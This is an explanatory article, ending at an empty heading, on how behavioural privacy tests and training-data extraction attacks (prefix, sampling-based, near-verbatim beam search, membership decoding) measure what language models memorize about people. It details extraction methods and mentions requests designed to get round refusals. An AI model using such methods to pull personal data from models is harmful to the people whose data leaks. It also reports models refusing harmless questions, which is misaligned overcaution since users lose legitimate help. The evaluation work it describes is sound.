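# Behavioural privacy tests and extraction attacks as measures of what language models memorize

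## What does it mean for a language model to memorize personal data?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from public web pages, and then turn it into products such as ChatGPT or Claude. That writing includes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as a name with an email address or phone number. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, call this inevitable unless developers work to remove it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, an open training collection, and estimated that it holds about 12.6 million email addresses and 280,000 North American phone numbers written without a country code.

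A trained language model sometimes reproduces pieces of its training text word for word, including addresses. Two kinds of test address this problem. Behavioural privacy tests prompt a model for personal data and score its response, mainly on whether it refuses. Extraction attacks are attempts to make the model reproduce text from its training data. The same model can do well on one and badly on the other because of how it learns and produces text.

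### How a model learns and produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of these steps, a formula that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, take as their starting point:

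P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Differences in token probability compound quickly over a string. If a model gives each token of an eight-token email address a probability of 0.9, the whole address has a probability of about 43%, compared with one in a hundred million at 0.1 per token.

The software writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so an unlikely continuation will turn up if the same prompt is run enough times.

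Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across the whole collection, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text but has had little training in answering requests. In post-training, developers use example conversations, human preferences and automatically checked tasks to make the model follow instructions, decline some requests and reason better. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which shows roughly how the two phases compare in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, building the base took about 47 days and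 post-training about 9.

Most scraped personal data therefore enters a model long before developers train it to refuse requests. Post-training data can also contain personal information. King and Saade point out that companies often adapt a model to their own private records at the end of training, when memorization is more likely.

### One address, four questions

In an invented example, a village choir's website tells members to send questions about fees to the treasurer, Ilse Tamworth, at heronlake52@example.org, and a crawler copies the page into a training collection. Four things might then be true: the address was in the training data, the model memorized it, someone can make the model output it, and the model outputs it in ordinary use. Each can be true without the next, though people often treat them as the same.

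A text's presence in the training data doesn't establish that the model retained it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble*. They trained models on ordinary web text with inserted test passages, including invented biographies with birthdays and email addresses. They randomly chose how many copies of each passage to insert, from none to 256. When they inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed memorization of them. Wei and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds, so fainter traces may have survived, but Tamworth's page could be in the collection without leaving anything detectable in the model.

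A model has memorized a text when it gives that text a much higher probability than comparable text it never saw. How much higher it must be is a statistical question. The comparison is needed because a good model also gives high probability to plenty of unseen text. Anyone who had just read the name could reasonably guess ilse.tamworth@example.org, but nothing about the name suggests "heronlake52". If the model gives "heronlake52" a probability of one in a thousand after the words on the choir's page, but gives made-up alternatives such as "otterfield38" one in ten billion, the most likely explanation is that it learned the address in training.

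Lawyers use a slightly different definition. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) says that a model has memorized a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion can be reconstructed from the model by any means. The two definitions will disagree in borderline cases, since a raised probability does not always make a copy recoverable. They agree on what matters most for privacy testing, which is that memorization happens during training and is a property of the model, whether or not the model has ever output the text.

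Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorized training text in its output. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defined a string as extractable if the model produces it under greedy decoding when given the words that came before it in a training document. Many later experiments adopted this definition. The test is demanding in one respect, because greedy decoding misses the string every time if some other token is more probable at even one step. It can therefore miss a memorized address that sampling would produce about once in a thousand tries.

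A model can memorize a long passage and still be extremely unlikely to produce it. Cooper and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, gave to 50-token passages from books, and compared them with passages from matched books outside the training data. They set a threshold for each book, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, above which predictability alone could not explain a passage's probability. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorized on any of these thresholds, yet someone drawing a billion samples a second would wait about three thousand years, on average, to see it. An email address is much shorter, so its probability need not be nearly so low, but a memorized address can still be too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

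The personal data a model reveals also depends on the prompt. In the Hubble experiments, attackers who already had most of a biography could infer the missing details with close to 100% accuracy from an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data contained the biography 16 times. (Parameters are the model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) Accuracy was much lower when attackers had only the person's name. Calling an address "extractable" is therefore incomplete without specifying the prompt and the number of tries.

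In ordinary use, hardly anyone who wants to ask about choir fees will paste in the choir's page up to the address. They will ask the chatbot whom to write to, and it may refuse, suggest looking at the website, or make up an address. Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can be made to do, from its propensity, which is what it does when nobody is trying to elicit the behaviour. This distinction also applies to the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper showed long, nearly exact passages of its articles in GPT-4's output, and OpenAI answered that this was not typical use of its product. Both could be right about memorization, since the newspaper had demonstrated a capability and OpenAI was describing a propensity.

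Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the situation to Google Books. Google shows searchers only snippets of the books and permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, but its scans still contain everything it withholds. Similarly, a filter or a trained refusal can stop a model from revealing Tamworth's address without removing it from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that the analogy slightly overstates developers' control, because Google can decide exactly which snippets a searcher sees and no developer can control a model's output that precisely.

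Inferring what was in the training data from a model's output is also risky. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) observes that a model given an unfinished request to email someone will nearly always complete it with something in the form of an address, whether or not the address exists. Some of these addresses will be real by luck or good guessing. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found that models recovered email addresses mostly when the prompt already contained much of the answer, typically the owner's name. How the model arrived at an address matters to a developer deciding whether to clean the training data, though it may not matter to the person whose address appears.

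### Why repetition and size raise the risk

Each time a passage appears, training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce it, and later text shifts them in other directions. A repeated passage gets this adjustment many times. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition on extractable memorization as the most widely corroborated result in the field. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. Tamworth therefore has more reason to worry if fifty directory sites have copied the choir's page than if it appeared only once.

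How much a model memorizes a text depends on how many copies the training data contains relative to its total size. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger collection memorized them less.

Larger models memorize more. Subramani and colleagues checked this on real personal data with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding an email address and looked for the exact address in the greedy continuation. The smallest model they tried, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.34% of the addresses, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 19.63%, or 42 out of 214. The models reproduced phone numbers far less often and with no clear trend by size, though the sample was small. For numbers without a country code,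 the largest model reproduced two out of 61, or 3.28%. Some of the four in five email addresses that the largest model did not reproduce may still be memorized, for the reasons above.

Model size is a poor guide to how much models from different families memorize. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families by giving each one 32 tokens of a training document and checking whether it reproduced the next 32. The share of passages reproduced exactly rose steadily with the logarithm of model size within a family, but differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, reproduced nearly 10% of its passages, and the first OLMo models reproduced the fewest. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the training data. They also found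 that models had memorized some passages made up of rare tokens but not some made up of common ones, which suggests an element of chance. Xiong and colleagues' survey still lists why larger models memorize more as an open question. Whether a model has memorized a particular address therefore has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the model's size and the number of copies in the training data.

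### Three kinds of test, and the access they need

A tester's options depend on the access the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts this access into levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data. A tester may have it with or without the weights.

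A behavioural privacy test asks for personal data, or for help in obtaining it, and scores the response. A chat window is enough.

An extraction attack is an attempt to make a model reproduce text from its training data. In the most common form, the prefix attack, the tester gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether it continues with the original text. The tester may need only prompts and replies to run the attack, but needs the training text, or a good substitute, to confirm a match. Access to token probabilities makes the test far more sensitive, because the tester can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text, such as an address, without waiting for it to appear in a reply.

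A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Most versions need token probabilities, and measuring their error rate requires texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

Outsiders seldom get this much access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access and tell them little about the model. The paper concerns dangerous capabilities, but a data protection authority investigating a commercial chatbot may well be in the same position, where it can chat with the model but cannot see the training data. If it asks for Ilse Tamworth's email address and the model declines, what has the authority learned about whether the choir's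 page was in the training data, whether the model memorized the address, and whether someone more determined could extract it?

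## What does a behavioural privacy test measure?

The authority has learned very little from one refusal. The chatbot may have memorized Tamworth's address and declined to give it, or it may never have memorized the address and declined because the request sounded intrusive. Evaluators who run a behavioural privacy test send hundreds or thousands of such requests and report the share that the model declines, which is its refusal rate. Repetition makes this figure steadier but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because nobody outside the model can see whether it had memorized the information it declined to give.

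### Writing the requests

TrustGen is a general benchmark (a standard set of tests) that scores models on privacy alongside truthfulness, fairness and other qualities. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain how they generate its privacy questions. Web-browsing software collects cases of privacy violations involving people and organizations, and a set of legal documents supplies rules from different countries. A language model turns this material into malicious questions, each with a cover story in which the person asking claims a role that seems to justify the question. A model then paraphrases the questions for variety, and human reviewers check their quality.

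In one published TrustGen sample, a self-described novelist asks how a character could secretly gather private information about students. In another, a security consultant asks how to exploit weaknesses in a company's credit-monitoring service. These requests for advice on snooping do not test what a model has memorized. A model trained on data with every name and address removed could still answer them all and score zero. Some of the requests also have little to do with personal data. In a third sample, a law student wants to get around Algerian restrictions on online sales of products that infringe intellectual property, and a helpful answer lowers the model's privacy score. Legal questions like this one make up one of TrustGen's three categories, which count equally towards the average.

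Testing whether a chatbot will coach a stalker is still worthwhile, but the test measures what help the chatbot gives, and the result would be the same if the chatbot had never memorized a phone number.

Answers to requests for a real person's data can at least depend on the training text. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) try to isolate such requests in *Multi-PA*, a benchmark of 31,962 samples for models that accept images as well as text. They built the samples by filling question templates with private things and details about those things. Some questions require the model to read a detail off the picture, such as a credit card number. Others require an inference, such as working out where someone lives from landmarks in a snapshot. The "memory leakage" questions are about details that the picture can't supply, such as the home address of a businessman in a photograph. A model that gives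 the right address either learned it in training or guessed it, which is very unlikely.

However, Zhang and colleagues do not check whether the address is right. They treat any answer to a private question as a violation, because checking answers against particular training records usually requires the training data.

Some older benchmarks checked whether the private information a model gave was correct. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's internal email, and compared the answers with the real addresses. Sun, Huang and colleagues also used Enron addresses in *TrustLLM* (2024), and reported both how often a model refused and how often it gave a correct address. They divided privacy testing into awareness (whether a model recognizes that something is private)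 and leakage (whether it discloses it), and Multi-PA adopted this division. TrustGen comes from several of the same researchers as TrustLLM, but its privacy score no longer includes a check for correct answers.

### Recognizing a refusal

The simplest way to find refusals is to search the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". This takes little effort and anyone can reproduce the result, but it easily misclassifies replies. Suppose a chatbot replies that it can't share private contact details, but that choir members usually write to heronlake52@example.org. The search will count this as a refusal even though the reply reveals the address. If the chatbot merely suggests asking the choir's secretary, it reveals nothing, but the search will count the reply as an answer because it contains no stock phrase.

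Many evaluators now use another language model to judge whether the whole reply amounts to a refusal. TrustGen, for example, uses GPT-4o. Such a judge can detect an address given after an apology, but it needs a definition of disclosure, and that definition varies from judge to judge.

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 350 replies to requests that people had designed to get around refusals. A majority vote of 12 guard models (classifiers built to flag unsafe text) matched the human label 51% of the time, no better than chance. The best single language-model judge matched it 80% of the time. Judges probably do better on replies to direct requests, which are usually plainer. Part of the disagreement came from judges failing to decode disguised text, which better judges could fix. The rest was about what privacy means. Some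 judges counted only explicit disclosures, while others also counted advice on where to look, and they disagreed over private details in fiction. Evaluators have to settle such questions before they can measure anything, and those who settle them differently will get different refusal rates for the same model.

### Turning replies into a score

The basic calculation is short:

refusal rate = requests refused ÷ requests made

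By this measure, Phi-3-vision, a small Microsoft model, did best on Multi-PA's memory questions. It refused 71% of them, compared with an average of 30% for the 27 models.

A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues add harmless questions about the same kinds of picture, such as the colour of the credit card, and average the refusal rate on private questions with the answer rate on harmless ones. Phi-3-vision refused 70.2% of all the private questions and answered 65.4% of the harmless ones, for a combined score of 67.8%. That was the highest score of the 27 models, but only 17.8 points above the 50% that a model would get by refusing everything or answering everything.

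TrustGen has no such correction in its privacy score. The 19 models that Huang and colleagues tested, all since replaced by newer ones, refused between 57.7% and 94.8% of the requests. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 79.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model refused 57.8%, so the larger model was more willing to help users such as the novelist and the law student. The smaller model may well have memorized less, because larger models in a family tend to memorize more, but TrustGen's refusal rates don't measure memorization and so provide no evidence for this.

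Huang and colleagues defend their method by calling refusal "the only true indicator of privacy understanding". Zhang and colleagues' results count against that. They asked each model separately whether the answer to each question would be private. Phi-3-vision recognized only 36% of the private questions as private but refused 70% of them, so it refused at least a third of the private questions without classing them as private. It also recognized 85% of the harmless questions as harmless but answered only 65%. Its refusals seem to depend at least partly on something other than a judgement about privacy, perhaps wording or subject matter.

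### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose two models each get 1,000 requests, each for a different person's email address, and each model refuses 900. Model A has memorized the right address for 50 of these people, and Model B has memorized none. When either model answers without having memorized the address, it makes up a plausible one.

If A's refusals are unrelated to which addresses it has memorized, it will answer about a tenth of the requests for those 50 people's addresses, and so reveal about 50 × 0.1 = 5 true addresses.

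| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Well-formed addresses given | 100 | 100 |
| True addresses given (expected) | 5 | 0 |
| Memorized addresses not given (expected) | 45 | 0 |

Evaluators can't distinguish these models by computing the refusal rate or by counting every well-formed address as a leak. They have to compare the answers with the real addresses to see the difference, and even then they can't detect the 45 addresses that A has memorized but withheld.

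The figure of five assumes that refusal is independent of memorization, which may well be false. If A's developers trained it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the judge counts that as a refusal, A's 100 answers could include all 50 true addresses. If A instead refuses most reliably when it has memorized the address, it might reveal none. A refusal rate of 90% is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 50 true disclosures.

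A single run also does not show whether the refusals are stable. A may always refuse the same 900 requests, or it may refuse any given request nine times in ten. In the second case, someone who asks the same question 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer.

Researchers can check whether a model leaks private training data by planting the data themselves. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models on pictures of forms filled in with invented personal details. They then tried to extract those details, and reported their success rate separately from the refusal rate. One model, PaliGemma, never refused to give a planted US Social Security number, whether they asked for it as part of a picture caption or as a category label. The attempts succeeded 25% of the time with captions and never with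 labels. PaliGemma's refusal rate of zero therefore didn't show whether it would leak the numbers.

### Four ways to misread a reply

One error occurs when the judge carelessly reads a reply that apologizes and then gives an address. Three others come from the scoring rules and would occur even if the judge read every reply perfectly.

TrustGen and Multi-PA both count invented data as a failure. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that fabricates an answer shows no better grasp of privacy than one that gives the real answer. This is partly right, since someone asking for a former partner's address should get a refusal and not a guess, and a made-up phone number may belong to a stranger. But a count of such answers measures how often a model complies, and calling it leakage is misleading. The rates of compliance and leakage can differ widely. In the sample that Nakka and colleagues used,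 human labellers marked 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, although as far as the researchers knew, the requested details did not appear in the Enron emails that supplied the names. Some of the details in the replies could have come from elsewhere in the training data, but many were probably invented.

A model can score well on a behavioural privacy test simply because it has no private information to reveal. Model B's 900 refusals protected nobody, since it knew no addresses, but it got the same score as Model A. Honest replies such as "I have no information about this person" make the problem worse. If the judge counts such a reply as a refusal, the model gets credit for knowing nothing, but if the judge counts it as an answer, the model is penalized for honesty.

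Some refusals are mistakes. The choir published Tamworth's address so that members could write to her about fees, and a chatbot that withholds it from a member raises its refusal rate without protecting anything the choir wanted to keep private. In the Multi-PA tests, GPT-4o refused about 26% of the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a request violates privacy depends on who is asking. A doctor may reasonably use a model to read a patient's scan, while an insurer doing the same could be breaking the law. They therefore assume an ordinary user with no special status, which is sensible for testing a public chatbot but would give misleading results for one that a hospital runs for its staff.

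### What developers publish

OpenAI (2025) says that before training, it removes duplicates and masks personal information that its filter detects. In post-training, it fine-tunes models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when it is available online. It lists a separate post-training step to make models less likely to repeat training data. OpenAI also lets people ask it to remove their personal data from its models' outputs, which is narrower than removing the data from the models.

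A chatbot that declines to give Tamworth's published address may therefore be behaving correctly by OpenAI's standard. Whether an evaluator should mark it down depends on whose policy the test is meant to check.

Developers usually report their test results in a system card, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, lists two personal-data scores on its standard test, 0.996 and 0.988, and a score of 0.932 on a harder set. An earlier model, o3, scored 0.92 on the harder set. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 card that language models grade each reply on whether it avoids output that company policy classes as unsafe. The scores are therefore not refusal rates, and "I don't know" passes like any other harmless reply. This avoids having to decide how to classify "I don't know", but a model can still score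 highly because it had nothing to disclose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the harder set consists of cases where existing models were falling short, so its error rates don't represent normal traffic. The score of 0.932 therefore doesn't mean that 7% of ordinary requests for personal data got an unsafe reply. OpenAI also runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards used in its products. The scores therefore describe the model's trained behaviour, whereas a regulator typing into the chat window is testing the model and its safeguards together.

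The harder set in the GPT-5.6 card covers eight categories, including hate, self-harm and violent illicit behaviour, but not personal data. OpenAI may still test for it, but the card gives no newer score to compare with the 0.932. Even if it did, the comparison would be unreliable, since OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the measure the "safe completion rate" and applies it to a model's actions as well as its words. It also reports how often models refuse legitimate requests, and finds that Astra improves on its predecessors in both respects. Counting these refusals is the same correction that Zhang and colleagues made by adding harmless questions, but applied to safety in general. Some developers also publish memorization rates, which they measure with extraction attacks instead.

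### What direct requests are good for

People who want a stranger's phone number will mostly ask for it directly. A behavioural test measures how a model responds to these requests, and does so well if the test requests resemble real ones and the judge applies a clear definition. With 1,000 requests and a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so a developer who sees the rate fall to 80% after an update can be confident that the model's behaviour has changed.

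The authority investigating the chatbot can use the same method to check a public promise. If the company says that the chatbot declines requests for private individuals' addresses, but it supplies an address in response to 300 of 1,000 such requests, the authority has good evidence that the promise is false, whether or not the addresses are real.

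## How do extraction attacks measure memorization?

A tester using a prefix attack to find Ilse Tamworth's email address would give the model the words just before the address on the choir's page. In the standard form, the tester takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 (roughly 35 to 40 English words) and lets it write the next 50 by greedy decoding. If all 50 match the original, the text counts as extracted. The tester repeats this for thousands of documents to calculate the extraction rate, the share of texts that the model completed correctly.

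The prefix attack is targeted, because the tester picks a document first and then looks for its continuation. In an untargeted attack, the tester prompts the model with something short or generic, collects a lot of output and searches it for training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used untargeted attacks in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), with membership inference to pick out passages that the model had probably seen. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by several of the same researchers, later used targeted attacks, with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, and required the next 50 tokens to match the training text.

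Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, consider targeted extraction the more serious privacy threat, because attackers often have part of a record already and want the rest. Targeted extraction is also easier to interpret. A tester who tries 200 addresses knows how many the model failed to complete. An untargeted attack that turns up ten real addresses doesn't show how many it missed, and the number it finds depends on how long the attacker runs it.

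Requiring a 50-token match guards against lucky guesses, although eight tokens would be enough to reveal an address. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 50-token prefixes from training documents and from matched controls, which are similar texts known not to have been in the training data. The model's first choice for the next token was right for 65% of the training texts and 58% of the controls. Its first choices were right for all of the next 50 tokens in 0.74% of the training texts and 0.02% of the controls. A string as unusual as "heronlake52" is hard to guess at any length, so tests on personal data can reasonably require a shorter match.

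### One try or many

Many commercial systems sample instead of decoding greedily, so a user who doesn't get the text the first time can try again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the extraction probability, p, which is the probability that the original continuation appears in a single sampled output. It is the product of the continuation's token probabilities, which a tester with access to them can get by running the model once over the original text. The chance of seeing the text at least once in n samples is then

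1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every sample misses.

Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 each. At the remaining position, it gives the right token 0.3 and a wrong one 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so the standard test records a failure. Sampling picks the right one three times in ten, and the extraction probability is

p = 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.18

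With 15 samples, the chance of recovering the whole text is 1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁵, or about 95%.

Hayes and colleagues found a very similar case in Pythia 12B. The model's first choice matched the original for 36 tokens in a row, but the next original token was only its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token and never returned to the original, although sampling would produce the full text 16.2% of the time.

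Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, which are part of the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the excerpts from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter one. With unlimited samples, the rates would rise to 9.04% and 16.07%. They would go no higher because Hayes and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out any excerpt containing a lower-ranked token. Few attackers could draw enough samples to approach these limits. Even with 500,000 samples per excerpt, only 4.4% of the excerpts had at least a 90% chance of being extracted from the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

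The greedy test can also overstate what users will see. If each of 50 tokens is the model's first choice with a probability of 0.92, the text passes the greedy test, but only about 1.5% of samples contain it. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, matching the number of excerpts that greedy decoding extracted took more than 17 samples per excerpt, counting an excerpt as extracted if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of samples that Hayes and colleagues compared.

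Giving a model a few more attempts at each prompt may reveal little additional memorization. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a model called Comma reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of single attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of prompts. It succeeded on those prompts in about seven of the ten attempts on average. Most of the texts it could reproduce within ten attempts were therefore easy to extract, and a tester would need many more attempts to find the harder ones.

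Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave open how many tries a test should allow. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more, if necessary by limiting queries per user. The acceptable risk also depends on the text. A stock phrase that appears once in a hundred samples does no harm, but a credit card number that appears at the same rate might, because a thief can check each candidate elsewhere and discard the wrong ones.

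### Near copies

Tests that require an exact match also miss near-perfect copies. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, can reproduce a passage of *The Great Gatsby* almost perfectly but add a space after a dash, and the standard test counts this as a failure. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore accept any 50-token continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They add up the probabilities of all these continuations to get the near-verbatim extraction probability.

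A 50-token passage has far too many near-verbatim variants to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two of the passage's tokens. Estimating the probability of a near-verbatim copy by sampling is slow too. If that probability is 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such copy, and reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000 samples.

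Cooper and colleagues' shortcut works because a memorized text must stay close to the model's top choices. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 (a geometric mean), and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. A beam search looks for such continuations by extending the prefix with each of the 40 most probable tokens and keeping the 20 most probable results. It then extends those in the same way until they reach 50 tokens. The last step leaves up to 800 complete continuations with exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim extraction probability, because the search may have discarded other continuations that were close enough to count. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as drawing 20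 samples.

Llama 1 13B, an earlier Meta model, had a 0.14 probability of generating one *Gatsby* passage exactly, and at least a 0.72 probability of generating either the exact text or a near copy. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extracted under sampling if its probability was at least 0.001.

| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia passages extracted | Exact match | Within five edits |
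|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test extracted about four times as many passages as the standard one. On Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero. The undercount grew with model size. On *Gatsby*, allowing near copies added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For 1,289 of those 1,606 passages, the exact text had zero probability under the sampling rule.

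For personal data, the tolerance has to depend on what has changed. A novel with slightly different spacing is still recognizably the same, but a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else or to nobody. If a model changed "please write to" to "please email" and then gave Tamworth's address correctly, a test that requires all 50 tokens to match would miss this. A sensible privacy test would require the address to be exact and allow the words around it to vary.

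### Partly memorized text

Chen and Shokri look for text that the model comes close to reproducing. At each position, they give the model the true text so far and check whether its top prediction is the true next token. They count the misses. The example with 49 easy tokens and one hard one has one miss. They tested continuations of ten tokens on seven kinds of text from the Pile, including code, mathematics and web pages. Pythia 6.9B had no misses on 10.5% of the passages, one miss on 8.2% and two on 10.6%.

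Chen and Shokri describe every passage with at least one miss, 89.5% of the total, as partly memorized. This is too generous, because a model can predict many tokens correctly without having memorized the passage. OLMo 2 32B got 58% of next tokens right on Cooper and colleagues' controls, so it would miss about four in every ten without any memorization. The Pythia models averaged about five misses on most text types and about three on code and mathematics. The case for partial memorization is much stronger for passages with only one or two misses.

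To recover such passages, Chen and Shokri use a method that they call membership decoding. It compares the target model with a smaller reference model, which has probably memorized less. If the target gives a token a much higher probability than the reference does, the target may have learned it from this particular text. At each step, the method considers the target's 20 most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

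score = 2 × target probability ÷ (1.5 × reference probability + 0.5)

In the earlier example, the target model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right token and 0.5 to the wrong one. Suppose the reference model also assigns 0.5 to the wrong token, because it is a common phrase, but only 0.01 to the right one. The wrong token then scores 0.8 and the right one about 1.17, so membership decoding chooses the right token, which greedy decoding would miss.

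In practice this works only occasionally. With a 70-million-parameter model as the reference, Chen and Shokri recovered 9.1% of Pythia 6.9B's one-miss passages and 0.2% of its two-miss passages, averaged over the seven kinds of text. Greedy decoding recovers none of these by definition. However, membership decoding recovered only 87.1% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right. Those passages slightly outnumbered the one-miss passages, so membership decoding on its own would recover about as many passages in total as greedy decoding, or slightly fewer. Because it finds some passages that greedy decoding misses, a thorough tester would run both.

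The passages contained no sensitive personal data, and most of the prefixes were longer than 100 tokens, which is more than many attackers would have. The attack also needs token probabilities from the target model. Chen and Shokri assume an interface that reveals the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and note that a developer could largely block the attack by revealing only the top one.

### The rates that developers publish

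Several developers run prefix attacks on their own models. Hayes and colleagues list Google, Meta and the developers of Pythia among those who had reported extraction rates by 2024. Google has published results for its downloadable Gemma models in *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and for its commercial models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *VaultGemma* (2025) reports Google's test of a model trained with differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any one training record can change the finished model.

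For Gemma 3, Google took a large sample of training text spread evenly across its data sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each text, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. It counted a text as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if the output was within a 10% edit distance, or about five tokens. The memorization rate is the share of all outputs that match. Google used broadly the same method for the other models.

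| Report | Exact matches | Approximate matches | Personal data in memorized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma*, March 2024 | Similar to earlier Google models | About 50% more text than exact | Some |
| *Gemma 2*, August 2024 | Below 0.1% | Higher than exact, but still low | 0.00026%, none of it high-severity |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, March 2025 | Much lower than earlier models | About 24 times exact | None found |
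| *Gemini 2.5*, July 2025 | Much lower than earlier models | Rising relative to exact | None found |
| *VaultGemma*, October 2025 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

These reports show that word-for-word copying has fallen, but approximate copying has fallen much more slowly, so the exact-match rates alone exaggerate the improvement. Approximate matches were about 1.5 times as common as exact ones for the first Gemma, 14 times for Gemini 1.5 and 24 times for Gemma 3.

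The personal-data results are harder to interpret. Google scans the memorized outputs with an automated tool that flags anything resembling personal information, and warns that the tool produces many false alarms, so a count of zero is somewhat reassuring. But the scan covers only outputs that already count as memorized. If a model reproduces a person's address but gets more than about five of the surrounding tokens wrong, the output doesn't count as memorized, so the address isn't counted as leaked.

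Gemma 2's figure of 0.00026% may be a share of everything tested, although Google describes it as a share of the memorized data. Finding even one case at that rate would take about 385,000 memorized passages. Since fewer than one passage in a thousand was memorized, Google would have had to test hundreds of millions of passages.

### What a failed attack means

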